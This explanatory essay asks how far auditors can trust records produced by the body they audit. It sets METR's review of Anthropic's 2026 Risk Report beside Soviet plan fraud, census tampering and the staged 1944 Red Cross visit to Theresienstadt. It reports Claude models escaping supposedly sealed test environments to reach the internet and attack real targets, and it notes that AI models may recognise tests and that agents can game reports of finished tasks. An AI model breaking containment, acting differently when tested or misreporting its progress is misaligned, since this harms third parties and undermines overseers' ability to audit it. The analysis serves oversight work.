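# Whether auditors can rely on a controlled system's own records and reports

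## What it means to rely on a system's own records

Auditors, historians and weapons inspectors often have to judge an organisation by documents that it wrote, kept and handed over. A historian of the Soviet Union reads files that the secret police compiled about their own cases. An outside reviewer of an AI company reads the company's account of its own safety tests. Historians handle such material through source criticism, which means asking whether a document is genuine, what its author could know and why the author wrote it. Financial auditors have their own rules for the same problem, and reviewers of AI companies are still developing theirs.

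A review from the spring of 2026 illustrates the difficulty. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed only a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, checked the argument. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, most of Anthropic's tests of the model's autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported the result in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

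Anthropic wrote the survey, gave it to its own employees, summarised their answers and supplied the background material. From that material and the model's published documentation, METR could see that the sentence left out part of the survey's history. Five of the 16 had at first answered differently. Anthropic then sent those five direct messages, and four of them ended up giving reassuring answers. The fifth never answered the question directly. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and added that it would likely have disagreed with the "very low" rating on the evidence in the Risk Report alone. It accepted the rating for other reasons, chiefly its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports, after months of use, that Opus 4.6 was automating any key field of research.

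### Records and reports

A controlled system is a state, an organisation or a machine whose operator decides what to record, what to keep and who may see it. In this case, the system is Anthropic. The auditee is the body under examination, and the auditor is the outsider who judges its claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, uses "frontier AI auditing" more narrowly, for rigorous checks that rely on deep and secure access to non-public information. A historian in the archive of a fallen regime is an auditor only in the looser sense, but he also depends on records that the body he is examining chose to make and keep.

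A record is a document or log that somebody makes in the course of the system's work, such as a ledger entry or a completed survey form. A report is an account written to inform or persuade a superior, an auditor or the public. The 16 survey forms at Anthropic and the direct messages to the five employees were records. The sentence about "none of the participants" was part of a report. Anthropic gave METR summaries of the direct messages instead of the messages themselves, so METR in effect received a report of them.

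Records and reports need different handling. A report is written for an audience, so its reader has to ask what the author wanted that audience to believe. In *Fact and Fantasy in Soviet Records*, the economic historian Harrison (2016) borrows the political scientist Robert Jervis's point that most communications carry two messages, the statement itself and the fact that somebody needed to make it. Anthropic needed to make its statement because its other tests had stopped giving useful answers. Auditors can check this kind of statement by tracing it back to the underlying records and seeing what was left out, which is how METR found the fifth employee.

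The reader of a record asks what job the writer was doing and what the form allowed them to write. Anthropic's survey offered "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)" as its lowest probability, so employees who put the chance at 1 percent and at 45 percent would have ticked the same box. Sixteen honest ticks in that box could therefore reflect almost no risk or a risk close to even odds, and METR treated this as a significant weakness in the argument.

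Internal records can be slanted, as outward reports can, because people at work generally know who will read what they write and what that reader hopes to find. Historians call the direction in which an author's interest or duty would bend an account its tendency. Harrison argues that Stalin and his successors limited what Soviet officials could assert in secret business just as they did in public. A police investigator who wrote only for his superiors still had to find the hidden enemies that the leadership believed in. Something much milder may have happened in the Anthropic survey. Its opening line told staff that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached "ASL-4", one of the danger levels in the company's safety policy, and the table with the crucial question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought the wording could have nudged people towards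 low answers, though it rated this a minor issue.

### Four questions to ask of a document

People who ask whether a document is "reliable" are usually asking four questions at once: whether it is genuine, correct, complete, and representative of what the auditor did not see. Each question needs its own evidence, and a good answer to one does very little to answer the others.

A document is genuine if the person or body named on it produced it at the stated time and nobody has altered it since. An auditor determines this from the document's provenance, meaning where it came from and who has held it or could have changed it. Suppose a governor invents a surplus of 10,000 tonnes of grain and reports it to a minister, who therefore signs an order to move that amount out of the province. The order is genuine, and it is excellent evidence of what the minister decided and decent evidence of what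 the governor had told him. But it is no evidence of how much grain was in the barns, even if many later documents repeat the figure.

Many Soviet investigation files are authentic but contain false allegations, which better proof of origin would not make more credible. Harrison used files from the Party Control Commission, which investigated wrongdoing by party members, and from the KGB, and he does not doubt that these bodies produced them. But many investigative documents of the period, especially from Stalin's time, allege treasonous plans for which no independent evidence existed, and investigators made up many of these allegations.

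A record is complete if it contains everything it should, and one that is accurate in every line can still be incomplete. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet from a supposedly sealed environment, and had found three incidents in which it did. The three incidents were real, but the search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while assembling material for METR, and Anthropic later reported that it contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million logs and found no further case of similar or worse severity.

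The July disclosure's figure of 141,006 looked exhaustive, and nothing in the document could have alerted a reader to the gap. To check the figure, an auditor would have needed a list of every run Anthropic had carried out under those conditions, and the company itself turned out not to have a full one. Errors inside a document often leave some trace, such as a total that does not add up, but a missing file usually doesn't, so the auditor has to learn from another source that it should exist.

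Representativeness is whether the material an auditor received resembles the material he did not. Anthropic sent METR, among other things, examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 makes. Even if each example is authentic and accurately described, the collection cannot show how often the model makes such mistakes, because Anthropic picked the examples. Brundage and colleagues have the same worry about what AI companies publish, since outsiders can rarely tell from it whether a company softened or withheld its negative findings.

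A failure on one question can also cause a failure on another. The Anthropic survey was missing one answer, which is a gap in the record. Anthropic then introduced an error into the report by writing a sentence that summarized the results as though the answer were there. METR dropped its objection to that sentence in an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct it, but kept its criticism of the survey itself.

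### The documents that AI companies produce

Most of the written evidence about advanced AI systems consists of four kinds of document, two of which are reports in the sense above.

A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests, abilities and safeguards. The developer's own employees write it. At OpenAI, David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports published with each major launch, and he left because he thought the industry far too careless. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes his resignation statement at length.

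A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much danger its models pose. The chapter on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains eight numbered claims, a list of limitations and an overall assessment of the risk.

A transcript is a record of one run of an AI agent. It includes the actions the agent took and often its reasoning text. Transcripts can be very long. The runs behind the four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work.

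The chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. It is hard to classify because the model produces it in the course of the work, like any record, but it also reads like an explanation, and investigators tend to treat it as one. Anthropic did so in July, when it wrote that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. After a longer investigation, the company said it should not have made such strong claims based on Claude's own statements.

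### Why auditors cannot refuse insider records

For the most advanced AI systems, there is often very little evidence that the auditee did not produce, so an auditor who set the auditee's documents aside would have little to work from. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that details about the technology and its risks have come primarily from the AI companies. The four incidents took place inside tests that Anthropic and a contractor had set up, and Anthropic found them by searching its own logs. The affected organisations may have logs too, but those would not show what task the model had been working on or what it wrote before it acted. For eleven months, until April 2026, filters meant to stop the models from helping to build biological weapons did not cover contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133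 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The public learnt of this lapse only from the August Risk Report.

Brundage and colleagues expect the dependence to grow because developers may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use, where no outsider can test them, and may publish less about safeguards to avoid helping people who want to break them. Anthropic gives similar reasons in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), saying that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would be useful to malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

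In METR's verdict on Opus 4.6, outside evidence could settle the matter because Anthropic had released the model. Thousands of people outside the company had used it for months, and METR had run its own tests. That evidence accumulated after the release, too late for anyone who had to judge the danger beforehand, and it would not accumulate at all for a model that never leaves the company.

Historians of closed regimes have mostly had to work with what the regime left behind. Harrison holds that no document deserves unconditional trust, but that a careful reader can separate fact from distortion by checking a document against its authorship, other sources and what is known of the author's situation. Auditors of the August 2026 Risk Report had very different amounts of material for such checks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section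 in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. They could examine how coherent the argument was, but they had no records against which to check its evidence.

METR had a private version of the same Risk Report's section on automated research, along with extensive internal data, when it reviewed that section. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold by then.

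## How false and incomplete records are made inside the system

An auditor with full access to an organisation's files still sees only what its staff wrote down, and those staff had targets to meet and superiors to please. The Soviet Union is a well-documented example because historians can now use its opened archives to compare what managers and officials reported with what investigators later found.

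### One figure on its way to Moscow

On August 31, 1943, tank factory no. 255 in Cheliabinsk, a centre of war production in the Urals, told Moscow that it had fulfilled its August plan. It did not complete that plan until September 15, which left it 44 percent short of its September quota at the end of the month. On October 2 it reported that it had fulfilled 100.3 percent of that quota anyway. Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, reconstructs the case from the files of party investigators.

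The workers could see that the factory was behind, but telling Moscow was risky. Soviet whistle-blowers usually complained about bosses who were much closer to them than the authorities they wrote to, and retaliation was normal.

The factory director had the most to gain from a false report, because missing the monthly plan by a single percentage point cost him a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of his basic salary. He had little reason to claim much more than 100 percent of the plan, because planners tended to raise the next target after a good result. In 16 party investigations that give the false figure, the median claim was 100.9 percent. Honest managers had the same reason to stop at the target, so a cluster of results just above it justifies a closer look but does not prove fraud.

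A buyer normally discovered a false delivery report at once, since the goods did not arrive. But he needed the supplier's goodwill to meet his own plan, and could often gain more by keeping quiet. The provincial party leaders could also have checked, but they were responsible for plan results in their region, so exposing the factory would have implicated them too. The party secretary in Cheliabinsk knew about the September shortfall and told the director to make up the difference by October 5.

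To check the figure, the ministry had to find someone in Cheliabinsk who had no interest in protecting it. On October 6 the minister congratulated the director on winning third prize in a nationwide production contest. The reports did contain a clue, because the factory had declared September finished and then showed no output for the first two weeks of October. Harrison thinks the prize probably undid the scheme, since the workers knew the factory had not earned it and began to grumble.

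Stalin knew he could not rely on ministries and regional leaders to report their own failures, so he relied on a few agencies for planning, statistics, party discipline and police work to tell him the truth. One of these was the Party Control Commission, whose files are the source of most of what historians know in detail about these frauds.

### What the fraud files contain

Harrison worked from Soviet court and party records on microfilm at the Hoover Archive. One set summarizes 59 of the 160 trials that followed a secret decree of July 1946 against false plan reports. The other contains 101 investigations by the Party Control Commission from 1943 to 1962, and investigators considered 88 of them proven. Earlier researchers had relied on the censored Soviet press and on interviews with emigrants, most of whom had held junior posts.

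The Russian word for the fraud was *pripiski*, "add-ons", meaning fictional goods in a report of plan fulfilment. The files allow a calculation of the false portion for only 10 trials and 29 party investigations. It averaged 25 percent of the plan in the trials and 22 percent in the investigations, with medians of about 22 and 16 percent.

Managers had several ways to make up missing output on paper. Some used workers, machines or land hidden from the planners, which made their productivity look better than it was. Only five of the party cases were of this kind, perhaps because the method needed no outside help and rarely failed. The tank factory counted the following month's output early and meant to catch up. Any agent, including software, that is rewarded for declaring a task finished can do the same.

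Others delivered work of lower quality than the plan required. In the last days of 1960, officials in Cheliabinsk accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although they lacked floors, plaster, water or heating, and in some cases roofs. City officials had already collected illegal bonuses for the previous year's construction. Residents made the scandal public, since they could see what was missing without access to any file.

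In the most elaborate schemes, the buyer took part in the fraud. In November 1960, farms in the Ovruch district of Ukraine were short of potatoes. The state buying office gave them receipts for 2,000 tons that they would "store" until spring and paid them 340 rubles a ton. In spring there were no potatoes, so the farms bought the missing crop back at 700 rubles a ton, as the contract provided. The farms could show a sale, the buying office could show a purchase and a resale at the planned margin, and all the documents agreed. The signs of fraud were a loss of 720,000 rubles on the farms' balance sheets and hungry workers in eastern Ukraine.

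Officials could also get real goods counted twice. In December 1958, officials in the Krasnyi Kholm district told a dozen farm managers to pool their cash and buy dairy products from shops in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. The farms then sold about one and a half tons of these products to the state as new production.

Collusion was normal. The average trial had about three defendants and the average party investigation about five, while buy-back and carousel schemes had more than 12 participants on average. In the largest of these schemes, from 1960, 76 people shared the secret: 39 farm managers, 24 local officials and 13 buying agents (Harrison 2009, an earlier draft of *Forging Success*). An auditor who asked a farm, its buyer and its district office to confirm a delivery in that scheme could have received matching answers from three members of the same conspiracy.

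Harrison also tries to infer what the investigators missed. The files contain more very small and very large groups than he would expect, and fewer with about three to five members. He concludes that mid-sized groups hid best, since they were large enough for members to vouch for one another and small enough to prevent betrayal. This is plausible, but it depends on an assumption about the sizes of all conspiracies, including undetected ones.

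His estimate of petty fraud is rougher still. Surveys of scientists suggest that about 17 admit to minor malpractice for every one who admits to fabricating data. If Soviet managers were similar, and a third of major frauds were discovered, only about one minor fraud in a thousand would appear in the files. The averages above therefore cover only the frauds that investigators wrote up, and the usual overstatement was probably much smaller.

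The commission's archive lacks a few fraud cases mentioned in its 1961 report on its work. The fifth of the population living nearest to Moscow accounts for half of the party investigations but under a tenth of the trials. Harrison suspects that connections in the capital protected offenders from the courts. In the 2009 draft he adds that people close to Moscow had more reason to expect a letter of complaint to achieve something. If so, the geographic distribution of investigations partly reflects where complainants lived.

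### Why detection seldom led to punishment

During the campaign of 1946 and 1947, the courts convicted 242 of the 249 people prosecuted between October and January. They sent most of them to prison and sentenced four to death. Judges also punished conspiracy itself. Harrison estimates that each additional defendant added about five months to the average sentence and more than a year to the ringleader's. By June 1947 new cases had become so rare that Russia's justice minister asked to stop reporting on them.

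In ordinary years the party disciplined its own members, who included most managers. Four out of five proven party cases ended with a transfer or a milder penalty, and investigators considered prosecution in about one in seven. Harrison found no relation between the penalty and the size of the fraud. The average loss in the party cases was more than ten times that in the trials. According to the earlier draft, prosecutors in 1949 dropped charges against three managers of the Azovstal' steelworks over nearly 130,000 rubles in illegal bonuses because the party had reprimanded them and they had promised to repay the money.

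Experienced Soviet managers were scarce, and a superior often could not tell whether a manager had cheated for himself or to get an impossible job done. The plan itself might also be wrong, and a false report spared the leadership from admitting it. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev demanded that meat deliveries rise from 8 million tons to more than 20 million within a few years. Aleksei Larionov, party chief of Riazan province, promised huge increases and claimed to have achieved them by double-counting meat, buying it from other provinces and including future deliveries. Other provinces copied him until the scheme collapsed in a public scandal and he shot himself. Harrison argues that consumers would have been worse off if Larionov had met more of the target honestly, because he would have had to slaughter even more of the herds.

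Khrushchev had publicly endorsed Larionov's promises, so he too had a stake in the false figure. The Party Control Commission was supposed to bypass the chain of officials who had an interest in what they reported, but it also failed to pass on bad news. It later apologised for not telling the Central Committee about warnings it had received of fraud in agriculture.

### The census of 1937

Sometimes the ruler changed the figure himself. In January 1934 Stalin told a party congress that the Soviet population had reached 168 million. The statisticians' own estimate was 160.5 million, which included a fall during 1933, a famine year. *The Failure of Demographic Statistics* (Tolts, 2001) cites the memoirs of Mikhail Kurman, who worked in the statistical administration. According to Kurman, Stalin added about eight million on his own initiative and told the head of the administration that he,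 Stalin, knew which figure to give.

In 1935 Stalin claimed that the population had a natural increase of about three million a year, which together with his earlier figure implied some 177 million by the start of 1937. Von Geldern's *The Lost Census* gives a higher projection of 186.4 million. The census of January 6, 1937, counted 162,003,225.

Ivan Kraval', the head of the statistical administration, had to deliver this number to Stalin and to Vyacheslav Molotov, the head of government. Kraval' (1937), in his report on the census, gave the figure without distorting it but added reassuring commentary, and the two deserve different degrees of trust. He pointed out that the population had grown faster than those of England, Germany, France and the United States, and he blamed "hostile class elements" for spreading rumours about the census. The published extracts do not mention the famine,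 only that numbers had suffered where resistance to collectivisation, the forced merging of peasant farms, was fiercest.

Kraval' attributed the gap to poor registration of births and deaths, on which the office based its yearly estimates. Tolts's account partly supports him. During the famine the registration system nearly collapsed in parts of the country, and nobody sent the statisticians reports on executions or on deaths among prisoners and exiles. Because the missing forms were mostly death records, a clerk could add up every form correctly and still get too large a population. The census avoided this error because it counted living people directly.

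The census had its own weaknesses, including a question about religion in a country that persecuted believers. According to *Believers' Responses to the 1937 and 1939 Soviet Censuses*, a Soviet textbook for statisticians had warned that such questions produced only distorted answers. People who lied about their faith were still counted, so the population total was much more reliable than the table of beliefs.

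The leadership kept the results secret until the late 1980s. During the Great Terror of 1937 to 1939, the regime executed three successive heads of the statistical administration, including Kraval'. The official charge was that a "gang of wreckers" under Kraval' had falsified the count, according to the 1938 newspaper report *Russia's New Census*.

A second census followed in January 1939. The new head of statistics reported a preliminary total of 167.3 million to Stalin in February, according to Statmuseum's *Censuses on the brink of the War*. In March Stalin announced 170 million, and the official result was 170.6 million. Tolts puts the deliberate inflation at about three million, through methods that included manipulating the control forms and adding one percent. After the executions, any statistician knew that contradicting Stalin could get them killed, so the agreement between the published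 census and his speech is not evidence that either figure was accurate.

### Invented plots in secret police files

Production and population figures at least refer to things that somebody could count. Secret police files often allege intentions or conspiracies, and historians disagree about who was deceiving whom in these files.

The American historian J. Arch Getty argued that officials pursued their own aims. He suggested that Nikolai Yezhov, who ran the secret police in 1937, prepared dossiers and pushed particular investigations to promote an agenda that may have differed from Stalin's. "Was Stalin a Weak Dictator?", a review article by James Harris, sets out the wider argument. On this view, Stalin made the decisions, but he got his facts from people who invented enemies to win money, promotion or security. They could therefore influence what he decided.

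Harrison rejects this in his 2016 paper, arguing that investigators could fabricate plots only within limits set from above. He borrows the comedian Stephen Colbert's word "truthiness" for a claim that people feel to be true regardless of evidence. Stalin held that hidden enemies were everywhere, that they worked with foreign powers and that the most dangerous were party members. He also held that experienced conspirators leave no documents, so missing evidence became another reason for suspicion. Investigators could use such beliefs to fill gaps in the facts, and sometimes to override the facts, but they were not allowed to invent anything else.

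If officials were steering Stalin, the files should contain plots that he had not yet suspected and that changed his mind, and the accusations should vary with what each agency wanted. If Harrison is right, the invented plots should repeat a few themes that the leader had already set, and those themes should change when the leader changes.

Some of his evidence fits his own view better. In 1934, Stalin wrote that a mutinous army officer was "of course (of course!), not alone" and must be a foreign agent, supplying the conclusion before the investigators had finished. After Stalin's death, his successors dropped the notion of the unconscious enemy, stopped looking for the worst enemies inside the party, and demanded independent facts before an arrest. If investigators had been inventing whatever suited them, a change of leader should have mattered less.

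Harrison also argues from the system's design. Stalin kept the investigating agencies small and divided, and forbade them to analyse policy, so that they could supply facts but not frame his choices. Vadim Bakatin, who took over the KGB in 1991, was surprised to receive almost unprocessed facts every day. The design is better evidence of what the leaders wanted to prevent than of what they did prevent. Managers and local officials deceived Moscow for years under the same system of control.

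The two views are also hard to tell apart, because an official who wanted to manipulate Stalin would have done best to write what Stalin already believed. Both views therefore predict a file full of foreign spies. A better test is to compare whom the investigators accused, and when, with what Stalin had said by then and who benefited. The limits Harrison describes applied to the kind of accusation, so an ambitious officer could still have been free to choose the victim, which is close to what Getty says of Yezhov.

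The two views are compatible to that extent, but Harrison's is more useful to somebody reading a file because it identifies in advance which claims are most likely to be false. An unsupported claim in a 1937 file that a Soviet engineer had links to a foreign intelligence service is very weak evidence that he did. An investigator had less reason to make up the engineer's job and address, because they served no theme of Stalin's. Harrison's account is much less helpful in explaining why the file is about this engineer and not his neighbour.

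### Bad records without deception

Many gaps in records occur without anyone lying. In 1967 the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, working with Egon Bittner, published the essay "'Good' Organizational Reasons for 'Bad' Clinic Records". His team had gone through patient folders at a psychiatric outpatient clinic in Los Angeles to learn how the clinic selected people for treatment. The folders often lacked the information the team needed, even when the clinic's forms had a place for it.

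Garfinkel thought the staff had reasons for this other than carelessness. Filling in forms took time from treating patients, and the staff had little reason to collect facts for some unknown future study. They also knew that somebody might one day use the folder to judge their work. In Garfinkel's account, a researcher wanted to read the folder as an actuarial record, from which a stranger could work out what had happened to each patient and count the results. The staff kept something closer to the record of a contract, which would let them show, if asked, that the clinic had met its obligations to the patient. Its brief and ambiguous notes made sense to colleagues who already knew how the clinic worked.

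An empty box in such a folder is poor evidence that nothing happened, and a completed one may show only that somebody had to account for that item. Ordering the staff to complete every form would fill the gaps, but they would then be writing for the inspector, which turns the record into a report.

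## How outside researchers were misled

When Stalin doubted a factory's figures, he could send party investigators to inspect it. Foreigners studying a dictatorship could not, and usually had to judge it by what its officials published or agreed to show them. Some believed too much, as the Red Cross did when it visited a Jewish ghetto in 1944. Others distrusted everything the Soviet regime recorded about its prisoners and greatly overestimated how many there were.

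### The Red Cross at Theresienstadt

Theresienstadt, or Terezín in Czech, was a fortress town in German-occupied Bohemia where the SS imprisoned Jews before sending many of them to Auschwitz. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Swiss organisation that inspected prisoner-of-war camps, began to receive information about the ghetto in 1942 and asked to visit. *What did he really see?* (Palmieri, 2026) uses the ICRC's archives to reconstruct the negotiations, which took 22 months. The Nazi authorities postponed the visit five times between the autumn of 1943 and the summer of 1944.

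The SS used this time to change how the town looked. Prisoners laid a lawn and planted roses on the central square, which they had been forbidden to enter, according to holocaust.cz's *Embellishment and the visit of the International Committee of the Red Cross*. Shops, cafés and a bandstand appeared. The prisoners also renovated some living quarters, especially on the ground floors of buildings along the delegates' route, and the SS set up a school where nobody ever taught a lesson. Officials went over the route several times in advance. On the day of the visit, they made the prisoners wear their best clothes and kept disabled people and war veterans off the streets.

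The SS also deported 7,503 prisoners to Auschwitz between May 16 and 18, 1944, partly to reduce the overcrowding, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's encyclopedia entry *Theresienstadt*. An accurate count of the bunks in June would not have shown an inspector how people had lived at Theresienstadt in April.

Maurice Rossel, a Swiss doctor working for the ICRC, arrived on June 23 with two Danish officials. Denmark had pressed for the visit because the Germans had deported 466 Danish Jews to the ghetto the previous October. The tour lasted about eight hours, including lunch, and covered a laundry, a bakery, a pharmacy, a bank and a post office. The visitors also came across a theft trial, a football match and a children's opera, all of which the SS had arranged. Paul Eppstein, who headed the ghetto's Jewish administration and had a bruise under one eye, welcomed them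 and gave them manipulated statistics on population, deaths and food rations.

Rossel's report followed the format the ICRC had taught him for prisoner-of-war camps, with headings such as housing, food and medical care. He judged conditions acceptable and wrote that some of the food could not be found even in Prague. He also wrote that the SS let the Jews organise their administration as they saw fit, and that Theresienstadt was a "final camp" from which people were not normally sent elsewhere.

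Rossel could see the food himself, but he could not establish in eight hours that the town's inhabitants were never deported, so he must have relied on what his hosts told him or on the impression they had created. The two Danes also missed the deception, but their reports were more cautious and left open whether Theresienstadt was a transit camp.

Most importantly, the delegates never spoke to a prisoner in private. Camp commanders always knew when the ICRC was coming and could prepare, as an AI model can when it recognises a test. The ICRC therefore normally insisted on speaking to prisoners of war alone. At Theresienstadt, the delegates could talk to hardly anyone except Eppstein and the Danish prisoners, and German officials accompanied them throughout. The Small Fortress, a prison next to the town, was closed to them. Rossel later recalled his escorts telling him that the people held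 there were none of his business.

Rossel did notice that something was wrong. In a 1979 interview with the French film director Claude Lanzmann, partly transcribed in USHMM's *Shoah Outtake with Maurice Rossel*, he said that prisoners of war usually winked at him or otherwise drew his attention to a problem, whereas the people at Theresienstadt were completely passive. He concluded that they were rich Jews who had paid for their privileges and did not want to lose them. The museum points out that he repeatedly fell back on antisemitic stereotypes. Fear explains the silence much better, since the SS could put anyone who spoke up on the next transport. An inspector can learn almost nothing from a lack of complaints when the host can punish witnesses.

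Rossel could have asked for a list of everyone who had ever entered the ghetto, showing where each person now was. He could also have asked to see upper floors and streets off the route, or to return at short notice. The ICRC had been allowed to send packages to the ghetto since September 1942, so he could have brought the names of some recipients and asked to meet them alone. The SS would probably have refused most of this, but he could have listed the refusals in his report. Readers would then have known that he could not check whether people were being deported.

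The ICRC could make some checks without German cooperation. Its own population figures for the ghetto left about 30,000 people unaccounted for, and other information placed them in Auschwitz. Jean-Etienne Schwarzenberg, who was responsible for the ICRC's relief work in the concentration camps, asked Rossel about this after the visit, but Rossel could not explain it. The German Red Cross had also seen the ghetto in June 1943, before most of the renovation. Palmieri writes that it found conditions acceptable, but other historians say that its delegate described terrible overcrowding and hunger and that his impressions reached Geneva within weeks. If they are right, the ICRC had an earlier description to compare with Rossel's.

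Farré (2012), in *The ICRC and the detainees in Nazi concentration camps (1942–1945)*, suggests that the ICRC agreed to a visit on these terms because it needed visits to get food parcels through the Allied blockade. Most of the food came from the United States and Canada, and the blockade authorities would only let it through if they had some assurance that it would not end up in German hands. Signed receipts and visits by ICRC delegates provided that assurance, even though the visits usually consisted of little more than a meeting with the camp's officers and gave the ICRC no control over who received the parcels. Farré thinks that the ICRC "was probably allowing itself to be duped".

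The choice of Rossel supports the same conclusion. The German Red Cross had wanted Carl-Jakob Burckhardt, one of the ICRC's most prominent members, whose approval would have been much more valuable as propaganda. The ICRC instead sent a delegate who had reached Berlin in April and whose only inspections without a more experienced colleague had been of three military hospitals. Palmieri argues that the ICRC expected a staged visit and wanted someone whose judgement it could later disown. Sending such a delegate limited the damage a favourable report could do, but made one more likely.

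Palmieri also argues that Rossel saw through the deception and tried to show it. He cites the astonishment Rossel repeatedly expressed in his report, the five of his 38 photographs that he took of a fire drill, and a picture of a concert where many listeners are facing the camera instead of the orchestra. This evidence is rather thin. People often look at a stranger with a camera, and none of these hints corrected the false statement about deportations. In 1979 Rossel said he had known the visit was arranged, but when Lanzmann asked whether he had sensed a farce at the time, he answered no. He still stood by his report. But his memory was poor by then. He said that the visit lasted two or three hours and that he joined the ICRC in 1942, which was two years too early.

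The SS deported more than 18,000 people from Theresienstadt to Auschwitz that autumn. In September the ICRC decided not to publicise Rossel's impressions, partly because the Germans might use them for propaganda, according to a message from an American official in Switzerland summarised in Jewish Virtual Library's *ICRC Won't Release Impressions of Theresienstadt*. But Rossel had given his photographs to a German diplomat, who showed them at a press conference to cast doubt on reports of mass murder. Himmler had also agreed to let the ICRC visit a labour camp, probably the "family camp" at Auschwitz-Birkenau where the SS held people from Theresienstadt. According to the Czech historian Miroslav Kárný, the ICRC dropped that visit because Rossel had assured it that nobody was sent on from the ghetto.

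The ICRC's own 1946 report on its work in the concentration camps did not mention Rossel's visit, so a historian who relied on it would have been misled by the inspectors as well as by the SS. The episode became widely known only through later historical research and the film Lanzmann released in 1997.

### Soviet economic growth

Few Western economists fully trusted the official figures for Soviet growth, which showed national income rising nearly 90-fold between 1928 and 1985. Abram Bergson, an American economist, rebuilt the national accounts for selected years from 1928 onwards, and the CIA later produced similar estimates. Both generally accepted Soviet counts of physical output, such as tonnes of steel, but combined them using their own price weights. In February 1987 the economist Grigorii Khanin and the journalist Vasilii Selyunin published a still lower estimate in "Lukavaia tsifra"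 (roughly "The Cunning Figure"), an article in the Moscow literary monthly *Novyi mir*.

| Estimate | Growth in output, 1928–1985 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Official Soviet index | nearly 90 times | about 8% |
| Bergson, continued by the CIA | about 9 to 10 times | about 4% |
| Khanin and Selyunin | 6 to 7 times | a little over 3% |

The official index left out most services, which Bergson and the CIA included in their estimates of gross national product. That difference in coverage is much too small to explain a gap between 90 and 10.

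Most of the gap came from prices. To add tractors to shoes, a statistician has to value both in rubles, and to measure real growth he has to use the same prices every year. Until 1950, Soviet statisticians officially used 1926/27 prices. A product introduced later had no 1926/27 price, so they often used its price when production began, and by then prices in general were much higher. After 1950 they used more recent base years, but factories could still use new models to raise prices by more than the improvement in quality justified.

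Suppose a factory makes 100 tractors in one year and sells them for 1,000 rubles each. The next year it makes 100 tractors of a new model that is 10 percent better and costs 1,500 rubles. If the statistician treats the new price as a measure of the tractor's real value, measured output rises 50 percent, from 100,000 rubles to 150,000, but the true increase is 10 percent. The factory made 100 tractors in both years, so an inspector who counted them would find nothing wrong.

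This error accumulates. An overstatement of slightly less than 5 percent a year for 57 years is enough to turn the growth that Khanin and Selyunin estimated into the official figure. Managers who reported fictional goods distorted growth rates much less, because such padding affects growth only when its extent changes. If every factory had exaggerated its output by 10 percent every year, reported output would always have been too high, but the growth rate would have been correct.

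Even an honest statistician has to choose which year's prices to use, and the choice can greatly change the measured growth of a rapidly industrialising country. Bergson found that Soviet output grew by nearly 12 percent a year between 1928 and 1937 at 1928 prices, but by only around 5 percent at 1937 prices. Machinery was scarce and expensive in 1928, but its production then expanded faster than almost anything else, and by 1937 it had become relatively cheap. The 1928 prices therefore gave more weight to the fastest-growing industries. Both figures are valid, but someone who quotes only one can make Soviet growth look exceptional or just good.

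Prices could also hide the size of the Soviet defence burden. Harrison (2001) estimates in *Providing for Defense* that, at prewar prices, defence took more than 60 percent of national product in 1942 and 1943, up from 17 percent in 1940. The share looked much lower at wartime prices because food had become far more expensive, while factories had learnt to make weapons more cheaply.

Western economists could not check such things directly because they lacked the internal price and budget records. Visiting the country was of limited help. In *There Was a Front, but Damned if We Knew Where*, Harrison (2019) describes the five months he spent in Moscow as a graduate student in 1972 and 1973. He could go only through an exchange agreed between the two governments. The Soviet authorities had recently barred two British economists, Alec Nove and Philip Hanson, from returning, so anyone who hoped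 to come back had a reason to be careful about what he wrote.

He also had to disguise his topic, telling his hosts that he was interested in inequality among peasant households when he wanted to study the economist Aleksandr Chayanov. The secret police had arrested Chayanov in 1930, and the Soviet authorities executed him in 1937 and kept the execution secret for another fifty years.

Some of what Harrison learnt in Moscow was accurate and useful. His monthly allowance of 180 rubles was about an average worker's wage, but he found it hard to spend because desirable goods were often unavailable. An index of official prices would not have shown this. But he could not have worked out from a few months there how much the economy had grown since 1928, or even learnt much about the building he lived in. The university tower was divided into lettered zones, which he took for an ordinary convenience.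 Many years later he learnt that Gulag prisoners had built the tower and that the zones had originally served to confine them. Before he left Britain, a Foreign Office official had warned the students about informers and sexual blackmail by the KGB. They wondered whether this was paranoid, and he writes that it took him forty years to understand the briefing fully.

Khanin and Selyunin could publish their estimate because censorship was relaxing under Mikhail Gorbachev. It persuaded many people partly because it came from inside the country. But it was not fully independent of the Western work, since Khanin also relied heavily on Soviet figures for physical output. If those figures were wrong, both estimates would be wrong in the same direction. Khanin's growth rates were well below the CIA's for the 1930s but above them for the 1950s.

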